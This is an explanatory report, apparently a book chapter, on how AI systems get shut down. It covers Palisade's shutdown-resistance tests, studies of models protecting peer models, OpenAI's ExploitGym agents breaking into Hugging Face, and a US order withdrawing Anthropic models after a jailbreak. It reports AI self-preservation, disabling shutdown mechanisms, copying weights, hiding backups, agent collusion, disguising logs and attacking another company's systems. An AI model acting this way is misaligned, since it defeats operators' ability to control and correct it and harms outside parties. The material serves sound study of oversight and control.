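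Palisade also tested whether the models were protecting themselves. In one version of the experiment, the researchers warned the model that the computer held its only copy and that it would never run again after a shutdown. Resistance rose substantially in every model that received the warning. Palisade regarded this as weak evidence of a survival drive, because the warning was unrealistic and the models had probably recognised it as fiction. In another version, the researchers asked the model to allow "the machine", rather than "yourself", to be shut down. This lowered the rate of resistance in o3 but not in any other model.

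When Palisade asked models to explain their actions, they often replied that they had sabotaged the shutdown because they needed to finish the task. But in some runs, a model replied that it had followed an instruction to override the shutdown, although Palisade had instructed it to do the opposite. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is therefore poor evidence of the cause.

### Google DeepMind's reply

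Researchers at Google DeepMind who study how models work internally suspected a more ordinary cause. Their paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, argues that the models had received two conflicting orders, to solve all the problems and to accept a shutdown that would stop them from finishing, and could not tell which took priority. The researchers built a similar test and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro through 1,000 episodes of each version.

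| Version of the test | Episodes in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Instruction to comply takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a notice that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

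These figures are not directly comparable with Palisade's, because the two teams counted different things. Google DeepMind treated anything other than immediately requesting the next problem as non-compliance, so the 93% failure rate in the first version includes episodes in which Gemini only tried to hand in its answers early or save its work. Gemini also failed some episodes by doing nothing, because it took this to be the way to accept a shutdown, so the clearer instructions also told it to keep requesting problems.

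With the same instructions, o3 and o4-mini complied fully over 500 episodes. Google DeepMind also tried Palisade's stricter wording in its own test and confirmed that it worked less well. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* reports that Palisade maintained that removing the ambiguity "often does not eliminate" resistance. Palisade also argued that models in real-world use will often face conflicting instructions.

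The two teams' results differ less than their interpretations. Both found that behaviour changes enormously with wording, and for o3 the remaining disagreement is between 2% and 0%. Thorstad uses the Google DeepMind result to argue that making the request and its reasons clear can remove the resistance. But the three models in that test did not include Grok 4, which resisted two times in three after being told that the shutdown mattered more than finishing its task, so ambiguity does not easily explain its resistance.

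Perfect compliance in a test also does not guarantee perfect compliance in use. With no failures in 1,000 episodes, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence, or 3,000 failures in a million shutdowns. Google DeepMind accepts that a larger sample might include failures, and does not claim that its wording would work in other settings. It concludes that the test shows a risk of accidents, in which a model misreads what people want, and offers little evidence of a model pursuing its own aims.

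A critic in the discussion of the Google DeepMind post thought this missed the point, because a model that blocks a shutdown to finish its task is doing what theorists had predicted. An explicit order can suppress the behaviour in one case, the critic argued, but developers cannot write an order against every harmful shortcut in advance. One of the researchers replied that a model may block a shutdown either because it would interrupt the task in hand or because training has left the model with a general tendency to preserve itself. The researcher thought the first explanation was enough to account for the experiments and no longer counted them as evidence for the second. The critic saw no real boundary between the two, since a model that reasoned further would conclude that staying switched on helps with other tasks too.

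### Training that rewards finishing

Ambiguity explains why a model might hesitate between two instructions, but not why so many models chose to continue with the maths. A third possible explanation is how developers train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers give these models huge numbers of maths and programming problems that a computer can mark. The model earns a reward for a correct result, and the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to it, including ways around obstacles. A model that stopped halfway would usually earn nothing. In Palisade's test, the model may carry on as though its answers would be marked.

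This reading can be checked, because it implies that a model should accept shutdown once shutdown counts as success. An outside experimenter reran Palisade's published code with instructions that gave the model points for solving problems until a shutdown notice arrived, and after that only for letting the shutdown happen. With the best version of these instructions, warning the model that it would never run again made no appreciable difference, though a strong drive to survive should have made one. The experimenter had tuned the wording on two of the models, so the results for those two deserve less weight.

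The training explanation fits Grok 4's persistence better than ambiguous instructions do, and it accounts for the differences between companies, which train their models differently. It does not explain why models ignored the shutdown instruction more often when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. It is also still a hypothesis, because outsiders cannot inspect the training runs. Even if it is correct, it would only partly reassure an operator, because a model with no interest in its own survival could still block a shutdown whenever it had work left to do. Companies are selling agents for their ability to keep working until a task is done.

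### Models that protect other models

An unfinished task cannot explain every case. A 2026 study by Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses tested whether a model would protect another model when its own survival was not at stake. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes the tests, which placed seven leading models from American and Chinese companies in a fictional AI company called OpenBrain.

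The model under test acts as a critic. In one scenario, it scores twenty pieces of another model's work, which the researchers have made bad enough to fail, and a failing score leads to the other model's shutdown. In a second, the critic can also change the settings that enforce the shutdown. In a third, the researchers ask it to clear files from a server that is about to close and holds the other model's weights. They also compare its scoring when it believes people are watching with its scoring when it believes they are not. The critic learns from company records or a memory summary how well the two models have worked together. Nobody asks it to protect the other model, and doing the job properly would lead to that model's shutdown.

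All seven models protected their peers to some degree, even peers they had a record of conflict with. They inflated scores, turned off the shutdown mechanism or moved weights to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the record showed a good relationship, and Gemini 3 Pro moved the other model's weights in up to 97%. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 more often objected openly, refusing tasks that would lead to a shutdown, calling them unethical and arguing that the other model deserved an appeal. Such refusals still obstruct the operator, though the operator knows about them.

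Models also treated their own shutdown differently when a peer was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when it knew of a peer and in 1% when it did not. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports larger jumps in a separate experiment on four models, from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. A company that tests its agents one at a time could therefore miss behaviour that appears once they work together.

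Song told Kahn that the prompts contained no language stressing the importance of the task. Google DeepMind researchers had reported in March 2026 that such language accounted for most earlier findings of models scheming to stay on, and that business users almost never write prompts that way, so the Berkeley and Santa Cruz results are harder to dismiss on those grounds. However, the records of past cooperation draw attention to the relationship, and a model trained on fiction about loyal colleagues might continue the story in the same way. Potter, Song and colleagues list role-playing as one possible explanation, along with patterns from the training data, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a genuine inclination to preserve other models. Song said they did not know which was right.

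An independent replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios but not its size. With 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship, rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the original results, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than twenty. The original team then reran its unchanged code on Gemini 3 Flash and also got different numbers, possibly because Google had since altered the model. Headline figures such as 99.7% may therefore come from a model version that no longer exists.

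The replication's most revealing test replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models tested protected the human about as much as they had protected an AI. This is strong evidence against the idea that AI systems are loyal to their own kind, and suggests instead that models go easy on anyone an honest assessment would hurt. Human managers can have the same weakness, but it still makes a model an unreliable supervisor of other models, a job companies increasingly give it.

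More capable models did not consistently protect their peers more. Among five sizes of the Qwen3.5 model, the larger ones generally protected peers less, though not with every increase in size. More reasoning before acting raised the rate of peer protection for Gemini 3 Flash and lowered it for GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

The replication also followed one small model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of training. The combined rate of the four kinds of misbehaviour hardly changed, but the model moved weights less often and more often behaved well only when it believed it was being observed. Developers who track only one kind of misbehaviour could mistake such a shift for an improvement.

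### Newer models

*Peer preservation in LLMs* reports that Kimi K3, a more recent Moonshot model, also moved other models' weights against instructions. The model's written reasoning usually acknowledged the conflict with its orders and gave a justification for going ahead, so these were not simple misunderstandings.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) gives a more elaborate example. In a simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro acted as an agent with broad permissions on its operator's accounts and instructions to "comply gracefully" with a shutdown. When the operator began to wind it down, Gemini published a backup of its memory files and asked readers to copy them. The operator told it to remove the backup. It removed the public request but made a hidden copy elsewhere, and stated in its reasoning that it would not disclose this.

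The agent had no maths problem to finish here, and the instruction about shutdown was clear, so this case fits a self-preservation explanation better than most of Palisade's trials do. But it is a single transcript from a search that Lynch and colleagues designed to find failures, so it shows that a model can behave this way, not how often models do. The agent also saved files describing its memory, not the weights it would need to run.

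Some developers have reduced related behaviour. In a 2025 experiment, Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down. It threatened to expose the affair. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on that test. In a June 2026 assessment, Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 engaged in risky behaviour on its own initiative less than Sonnet 4.6 did, but remarked much more often that it might be in a test.

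OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Transformer reports extensive results suggesting that it is better aligned than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI also conceded that it would probably not notice if the model covertly underperformed. The general alignment results are encouraging, but they do not measure how often either model would interfere with a shutdown.

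### Willingness and ability

These experiments concern the fourth of the five conditions for a shutdown, that the system does not prevent it. They show that a model can violate this condition without hostile instructions, and they help developers find wording or training that makes such interference less likely. The rates depend on the prompt. Adding one sentence reduced Grok 4's rate from 67% to 2%, so the rate is not a fixed property of the model or an estimate of how likely it is to resist an operator in real use.

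Test awareness makes the rates even harder to interpret because it can raise or lower them. Google DeepMind found that Gemini raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle in 33% of the episodes in which it failed to comply without advance warning, and in 89% of the much rarer failures after a warning. Some of the apparent resistance may therefore have been an attempt to win a game. In other tests awareness seems to improve behaviour, so good results deserve at least as much suspicion as bad ones. Lynch and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate in the email scenario rose from zero to about 7% when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test.

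Thorstad doubts that such tests predict resistance in a catastrophe, partly because Palisade studied only one task. That reason no longer holds, because the later experiments found the behaviour in several kinds of task and in models from several companies. However, none of them tested whether a model would still resist after a person explained that people would be hurt.

The experiments provide even less evidence about whether a model could defeat an operator who was trying to shut it down. Palisade left the shutdown program on a machine that the model was free to alter, and nobody stood by to respond. Hosted models such as o3 ran on other servers, which the program did not control, so disabling it kept the test machine on but did not protect the model. A real operator has switches outside the agent's machine and can try a second one if the first fails. To defeat that operator, a model would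 need to reach those switches or copy itself somewhere else, and stay unnoticed while doing so.

Palisade wrote in July 2025 that the models of the time posed no significant threat to human control because they could not carry out long plans. It cited tests in which agents could copy weights out of weakly protected systems but could not keep themselves running reliably afterwards. That assessment is now out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to another company, Hugging Face. Estimates of what a current model could do against a defended off switch have to come from security tests and incidents like that one. Whatever made the models resist, the practical lesson of Palisade's work is that an operator should keep the means of shutdown where the agent has no permission to change it.

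## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Palisade tested its models on an undefended machine. In July 2026, a large group of agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI owned the agents' models, ran them on its own infrastructure and had no customers depending on them, so they should have been easy to stop. But the company did not begin the shutdown that ended the episode until 19 July, although its staff had seen signs of trouble in late May.

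The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had turned off some safeguards so that the test would show the models' full abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents that got stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. They discovered they could leave messages for one another in a software store, an internal service from which they were allowed to install programs.

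*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR and the research organisation Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

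### From the first messages to the shutdown

The dates in this timeline come from OpenAI's technical report, with times in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left each other requests for missing files during training | |
| Late May | Reached the internet through the software store | An OpenAI team saw some of the messages and the internet access |
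| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | Responders to an alert traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run need not be stopped |
| 4 July | Overloaded the software store until it failed | |
| 5 July | | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access, took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 6–7 July | | OpenAI brought a rebuilt store online and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |
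| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again, set up a new message board and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced that an unknown AI system had attacked it |
| 19 July | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert reached OpenAI at 12:03, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and blocked ExploitGym completely |

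The decision of 27 June attracted the most attention after OpenAI published its report, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with it. OpenAI does not explain the advice to let the run continue. One possible reason is that agents in ExploitGym are supposed to hack software, so an alert about hacking would have looked like a sign that the test was working rather than a sign of misbehaviour.

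By then, the responders had worked out that agents were using the software store as a message board and as a route into the network. An internal team had seen similar behaviour a month earlier. Yet OpenAI states that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. They treated the outage as a break-in to one piece of software. They fixed the flaw the agents had used, reported it to the software's maker and rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the messages.

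Stopping the June run would probably not have prevented the attack by itself, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that OpenAI launched on or after 7 July. OpenAI had paused a number of evaluations after the outage. The more damaging decision was to restart them before anyone with authority understood what the agents had been doing. A halt on 27 June might still have helped if it had led to a longer investigation.

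Despite the repairs, agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, within about a day of the restart, and had a new message board running that afternoon. OpenAI notes that it had trained the research model during the weeks when agents had an unintended message board and internet access. Its investigators also found that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. Erasing the board removed the messages but left the learned behaviour in the model's weights, so new instances could repeat it.

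### Who ended the attack

The attack lost most of its force before either company knowingly stopped an agent. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment. By early that day, all eleven agents that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them, because they had not been discussing an approaching limit on their running time. METR could not identify the process, and OpenAI's report does not explain why the agents stopped, so the most effective interruption of the attack may have been accidental.

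Hugging Face dealt with the remaining agents. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort through security signals, detected the intrusion. The company closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. It also contacted Modal, a cloud company, because the agents were working from a machine that one of Modal's customers rented.

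Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the material looked like a hacking attempt. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run itself, and reconstructed more than 17,000 actions in hours instead of days. Defenders who depend on a model hosted by another company may therefore be unable to use it when they need to investigate an attack.

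Hugging Face could only act on its own systems. It did not know who was running the agents, and shutting them out did not end any of the runs at OpenAI. Between 13 and 19 July, agents turned back to OpenAI's internal network. An alert eventually started the wider response, but responders did not begin stopping the runs until five and a half hours later. In that time, agents took administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. At 17:34, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs, one agent solved its assigned task in the intended way.

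OpenAI could stop the agents once it had recognised the problem, but completing the shutdown took longer. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models and moved the weights to restricted storage. Two days later, OpenAI ended all training and use of the model mainly responsible and of models derived from it. On 29 July, it found another version from the same family still running and shut that down too. OpenAI did not report deleting the weights.

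### How OpenAI learned that it was responsible

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer and asked whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The alert on OpenAI's own network two days later did not indicate any link to Hugging Face.

The connection emerged on 20 July. While examining files that the agents had stored with an outside service, OpenAI's responders found credentials for Hugging Face's systems and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. Its investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's software store and the same outside storage account. Willison (2026) describes this exchange in a timeline compiled from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI disclosed its responsibility on 21 July, more than a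 week after its agents had first broken in.

Neither company could have worked out what had happened so quickly alone. Hugging Face had detailed records of the attack but did not know who was running the agents. OpenAI, which was running them, did not know about the attack. They made the connection because Hugging Face had gone public and OpenAI got in touch about stolen credentials. Colgan and colleagues' invented example contains a similar gap in knowledge.

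### Where the accounts differ

Hugging Face at first described a single autonomous system working through many short-lived computing environments. Its later technical timeline still refers to "the agent" and counts about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July (summary reproduced in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). METR's figure of 700 participants suggests that an owner would have had to stop many agents rather than one. Ending any one run would have achieved little, since other agents could read its discoveries on the message board and continue from there.

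The accounts also disagree about the motive. Hugging Face concluded that the agent wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR found that the agents mostly wanted to know how the test was marked. Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time, about 60 were mainly interested in the marking program and about 30 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed that the marking program would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed without attacking another company.

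OpenAI's August report dated the agents' first activity on Hugging Face two months earlier than previous accounts had. On 13 May, an agent looking for a missing file searched the site and tried a user's login token that was already exposed on the internet. On 26 May, other agents used such tokens to create material on the platform and relay requests through it. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting this activity with the July attack, which came from a different research project. Even so, its agents had been using other people's accounts for weeks before the period covered by Hugging Face's reconstruction. This is consistent with METR's account, in which OpenAI researchers described a general tendency among agents to improvise message boards since at least May, but less consistent with OpenAI's description of the incident as "an outlier scenario".

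The accounts conflict on whether the agents corrupted the records of their own behaviour. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of an agent's actions affected the logs its graders or monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it reviewed, in which an agent succeeded in disguising a command or its result. These were small tests, and the two statements may refer to different runs or logs. An owner who relies on logs to notice misbehaviour needs to know which statement applies to those logs.

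OpenAI's accounts of its missed warnings also differ. The technical report acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter public summary published the same day, says they "should have". The summary is franker on this point, but its timeline leaves out the alert of 27 June.

Outsiders have not examined that decision. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. METR gives 26 June as the formal starting date, though nearly all the transcripts it reviewed date from 7 July or later. The review did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation or its planned changes. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to check key findings,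 but the account of who knew what, and when, is still essentially OpenAI's own.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that no other industry would call such a review independent. METR took no payment and states that the removals did not matter to its conclusions, except where noted. It also acknowledges that wanting companies to remain willing to share information influenced some of its drafting. Another weakness is that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, because three people were covering about 1,300 very long ones in six days. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled it.

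### Did the agents resist being stopped?

None of these accounts describes an agent trying to prevent OpenAI from ending its run. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because METR did not see transcripts from 19 July, when OpenAI began the shutdown. But the transcripts it did see contain considerable evidence against the agents having a simple drive to survive.

Many agents agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of finishing, or to end their runs, because the results would help others on the board. Some tried to recruit agents with little running time left. One agent with plenty of time left hesitated before such an experiment, then wrote: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget. The group's work could therefore outlast any of its members without any member trying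 to keep itself running, which made the group robust in the sense used in the essay on un-unpluggability.

The agents worked around people and programs that got in their way. *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that Hugging Face's forensic account shows the agents rebuilding access whenever defenders closed one path. METR found that agents often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks at both companies, but only rarely about hiding from people. After Hugging Face shut them out for good, some of the remaining agents mistook this for a technical fault, and one decided to wait until the service recovered. This looks like the persistence OpenAI had trained into the model, and it resembles the behaviour in Palisade's tests.

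An owner cannot count on agents to report one another. In this incident, no agent told a human what was happening. METR searched all its transcripts and found between three and six in which an agent considered doing so. Many others recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to join, but more than 90% of those already active on the board took part.

The situation on 19 July was more worrying in one respect, because the secrets that agents read that day included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which had raised the alert. OpenAI does not report that any agent used them to interfere with the monitoring or the shutdown. But agents with both administrator access and these credentials might have been able to, and each day of delay gave them more opportunity to acquire both. A system can become harder to stop by collecting access for other reasons, even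 if it never sets out to resist shutdown.

### A failure of recognition and authority

OpenAI fell short mainly on notice and authority, two of the five conditions for a shutdown. Its monitoring worked in the narrow sense that alerts went off on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. People then had to recognise that the agents themselves were the problem, which is much harder than noticing a symptom, and their explanations of the first two alerts understated what was wrong.

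Authority failed for a related reason. OpenAI had every right to stop the evaluation, and the staff on call could recommend doing so, but they had no rule for deciding when strange behaviour by agents was serious enough to stop a run, or whom to tell. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour does not fit neatly into its usual categories of safety or security incident. The people who knew about the message board and the people who decided on the restart were therefore working from different information.

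The remaining conditions mostly held. OpenAI could locate the runs once it looked for them, though the version it found on 29 July shows that even an owner may not have a complete list of what is running. The agents did not block the shutdown. The disruption was also tolerable, since halting a test in June would have inconvenienced only researchers. Delay made the disruption much greater. OpenAI later paused part of the training of its newest models and, as of 26 August, was still holding back its largest planned run.

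The incident falls just short of a loss of control in the strict sense, because OpenAI could readily stop the agents once it understood what they were doing. But the ability to shut agents down is of little use to a third party such as Hugging Face if the order comes eight days after the break-in. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. OpenAI also uses the phrase "warning shot".

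The security expert Bruce Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compares the case with the Morris worm of 1988, an experiment that escaped onto the early internet and led to its author's conviction. One of his readers replied that prosecutors proved intent in that case, whereas OpenAI's conduct looks more like recklessness, which the law was not written to cover. If that is right, a company can own agents that break into another firm without committing the crime that a human intruder would. Within days of the disclosure, members of Congress introduced a bill on the separate question of shutdown.

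### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI's most important change makes pausing the default response to a severe alert. On 27 June, a run continued unless somebody made the case for stopping it. Automated monitors now read agents' written reasoning and actions during training and testing, and the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects those staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

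The rule still depends on how the monitors grade alerts and which alerts staff consider false. The responders in June correctly identified the source of the activity, but could have decided that hacking was normal in a hacking test. OpenAI is therefore also defining which behaviours require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. Specifying who may approve a restart addresses the mistake of 7 July most directly.

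OpenAI is also building tools to find and halt every evaluation of a given type across the company, which suggests that its responders had no quick way to do this in July. It is working on a system that ends an evaluation automatically if nobody responds to the alert, and eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without human involvement. That would remove the delay of waiting for a person but cause more false alarms, which do little harm when a test has no outside users.

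OpenAI has also tightened the isolation of its test environments and added several independent barriers, so that a single flaw should no longer give agents access to the internet. In training, it is rewarding models for reporting that a task is broken or stopping safely. These rewards address the cause more directly than stronger isolation does, because 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had solved.

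OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, an advantage they would not have against a new kind. The earlier record also suggests that an extra day's warning would have helped only if someone had acted on it, since OpenAI's staff had already received warnings weeks before.

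## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

In June 2026, the US government got two Anthropic models withdrawn worldwide in one evening, though it owned neither. At 5:21 p.m. in Washington on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone late that evening.

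Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

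### From a limit on foreigners to a worldwide withdrawal

Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence from his department before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, but he did not order it to switch anything off. He also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to the Bloomberg report that News Times (2026) reprinted. The restriction also applied inside the United States, because export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as sending it to that person's home country. It therefore covered Anthropic's foreign staff, apart from permanent residents.

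Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A user's internet address suggests their location but not their nationality, and one American company's account may serve engineers from several countries. Because the order took effect at once, Anthropic could not build a system of checks first, and it had to block all users to be sure of excluding every foreigner. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) called the practical effect a "global kill switch".

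Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to block chip sales to particular buyers in China, but never one this broad. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House hearing in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to.

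Lawyers doubted whether letting someone use a hosted model is an export. That depends on which part of the system the government treats as the exported technology.

| What counts as the export | Who loses access | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign staff who handle them | Closest fit with export law, though the Trump administration had rescinded the rule that listed weights |
| Particular dangerous answers | Foreign users who obtain those answers | Arguable, but the letter covered whole models and did not mention answers |
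| Any use of the running model | Every foreign national | Doubtful, because export controls have not traditionally covered remote use of software |

The letter appears to have relied on the broadest reading. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls that a considerable stretch, since a user sends a prompt, gets a reply and never sees the weights. Commerce could answer that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on enough of those replies, a practice called distillation that Anthropic itself has complained about. But the department's rules already exempt software in the form that machines execute, even though engineers can, with effort, reconstruct the original code from it. Lutnick also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, to support a worldwide restriction. On 23 June, a company called Legion Legaltech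 sued to challenge the order.

These doubts did not delay the withdrawal. Anthropic complied before disputing the order, so the threat of penalties was enough to make the order work, whether or not a court would have upheld it.

### How serious was the danger?

Lutnick did not explain in his letter what had gone wrong, but the explanation came out over the following days. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. PBS reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with White House officials on the day of the order. At the hearing, Kessler would not confirm this and said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation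 of the risks, not on a phone call.

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the order. He said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable, and that the administration reluctantly used export control as a last resort after it asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model and Anthropic refused.

Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. It found that several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws when tested on the same material. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. On the night of the order, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that no developer can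 make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that new releases would stop across the industry if one narrow bypass justified a recall.

Anthropic had a large commercial interest in reaching that result. But Kessler told Congress that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, is responsible for assessing models. Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers consider both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is hard to see what evaluation supported a worldwide restriction.

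The government's haste is easier to defend than its reasons. On 12 June it had a warning from a credible source about a three-day-old model that was unusually good at hacking. Withdrawing access is reversible, so officials could reasonably have stopped the model first and investigated afterwards. That argument weakened with each of the eighteen days the restriction lasted.

### Eighteen days without Fable

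Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised that Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models remained available, and customers could also turn to competitors. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses could have depended on it. The fifth condition for a shutdown, that the losses be bearable, was therefore unusually easy to meet.

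Security teams had more to lose. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the loss stunted allies' cyber capabilities. The ban may also do longer-term harm to the programme the administration was running at the time to persuade other countries to buy American AI. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, complained in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the government had shown it would "arbitrarily and abruptly" take America's best models away from foreign users.

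The models came back in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved American organisations. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide the next day. In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Cody (2026) takes the reversal as evidence that such a restriction is hard to sustain while comparable abilities remain available elsewhere. Lutnick's letter, which Frenkel and Swanson saw for the New York Times, gave a different reason, crediting Anthropic with taking steps to address the risks.

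DW lists three commitments by Anthropic in that letter: to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. In its own announcement, Anthropic also promised officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, so that they could test the models and their safeguards before release. It offered a large amount of computing power for government research and dedicated teams to work on shared priorities.

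Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block Amazon's technique, and reports that it does so in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. The classifier also blocks harmless requests during ordinary programming more often than before. Fable came back slightly more restrictive because the government had been able to bargain over its behaviour while it was offline.

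### What remained switched on

The order produced only withdrawal, one of the three degrees of switching off. Nobody deleted the weights or asked Anthropic to. Anthropic's American staff could lawfully keep using both models, and some instances must have kept running, since the company tested its new safeguards before access returned. Anthropic restored Fable 5 a day after the controls ended, which it could not have done if it had destroyed the weights.

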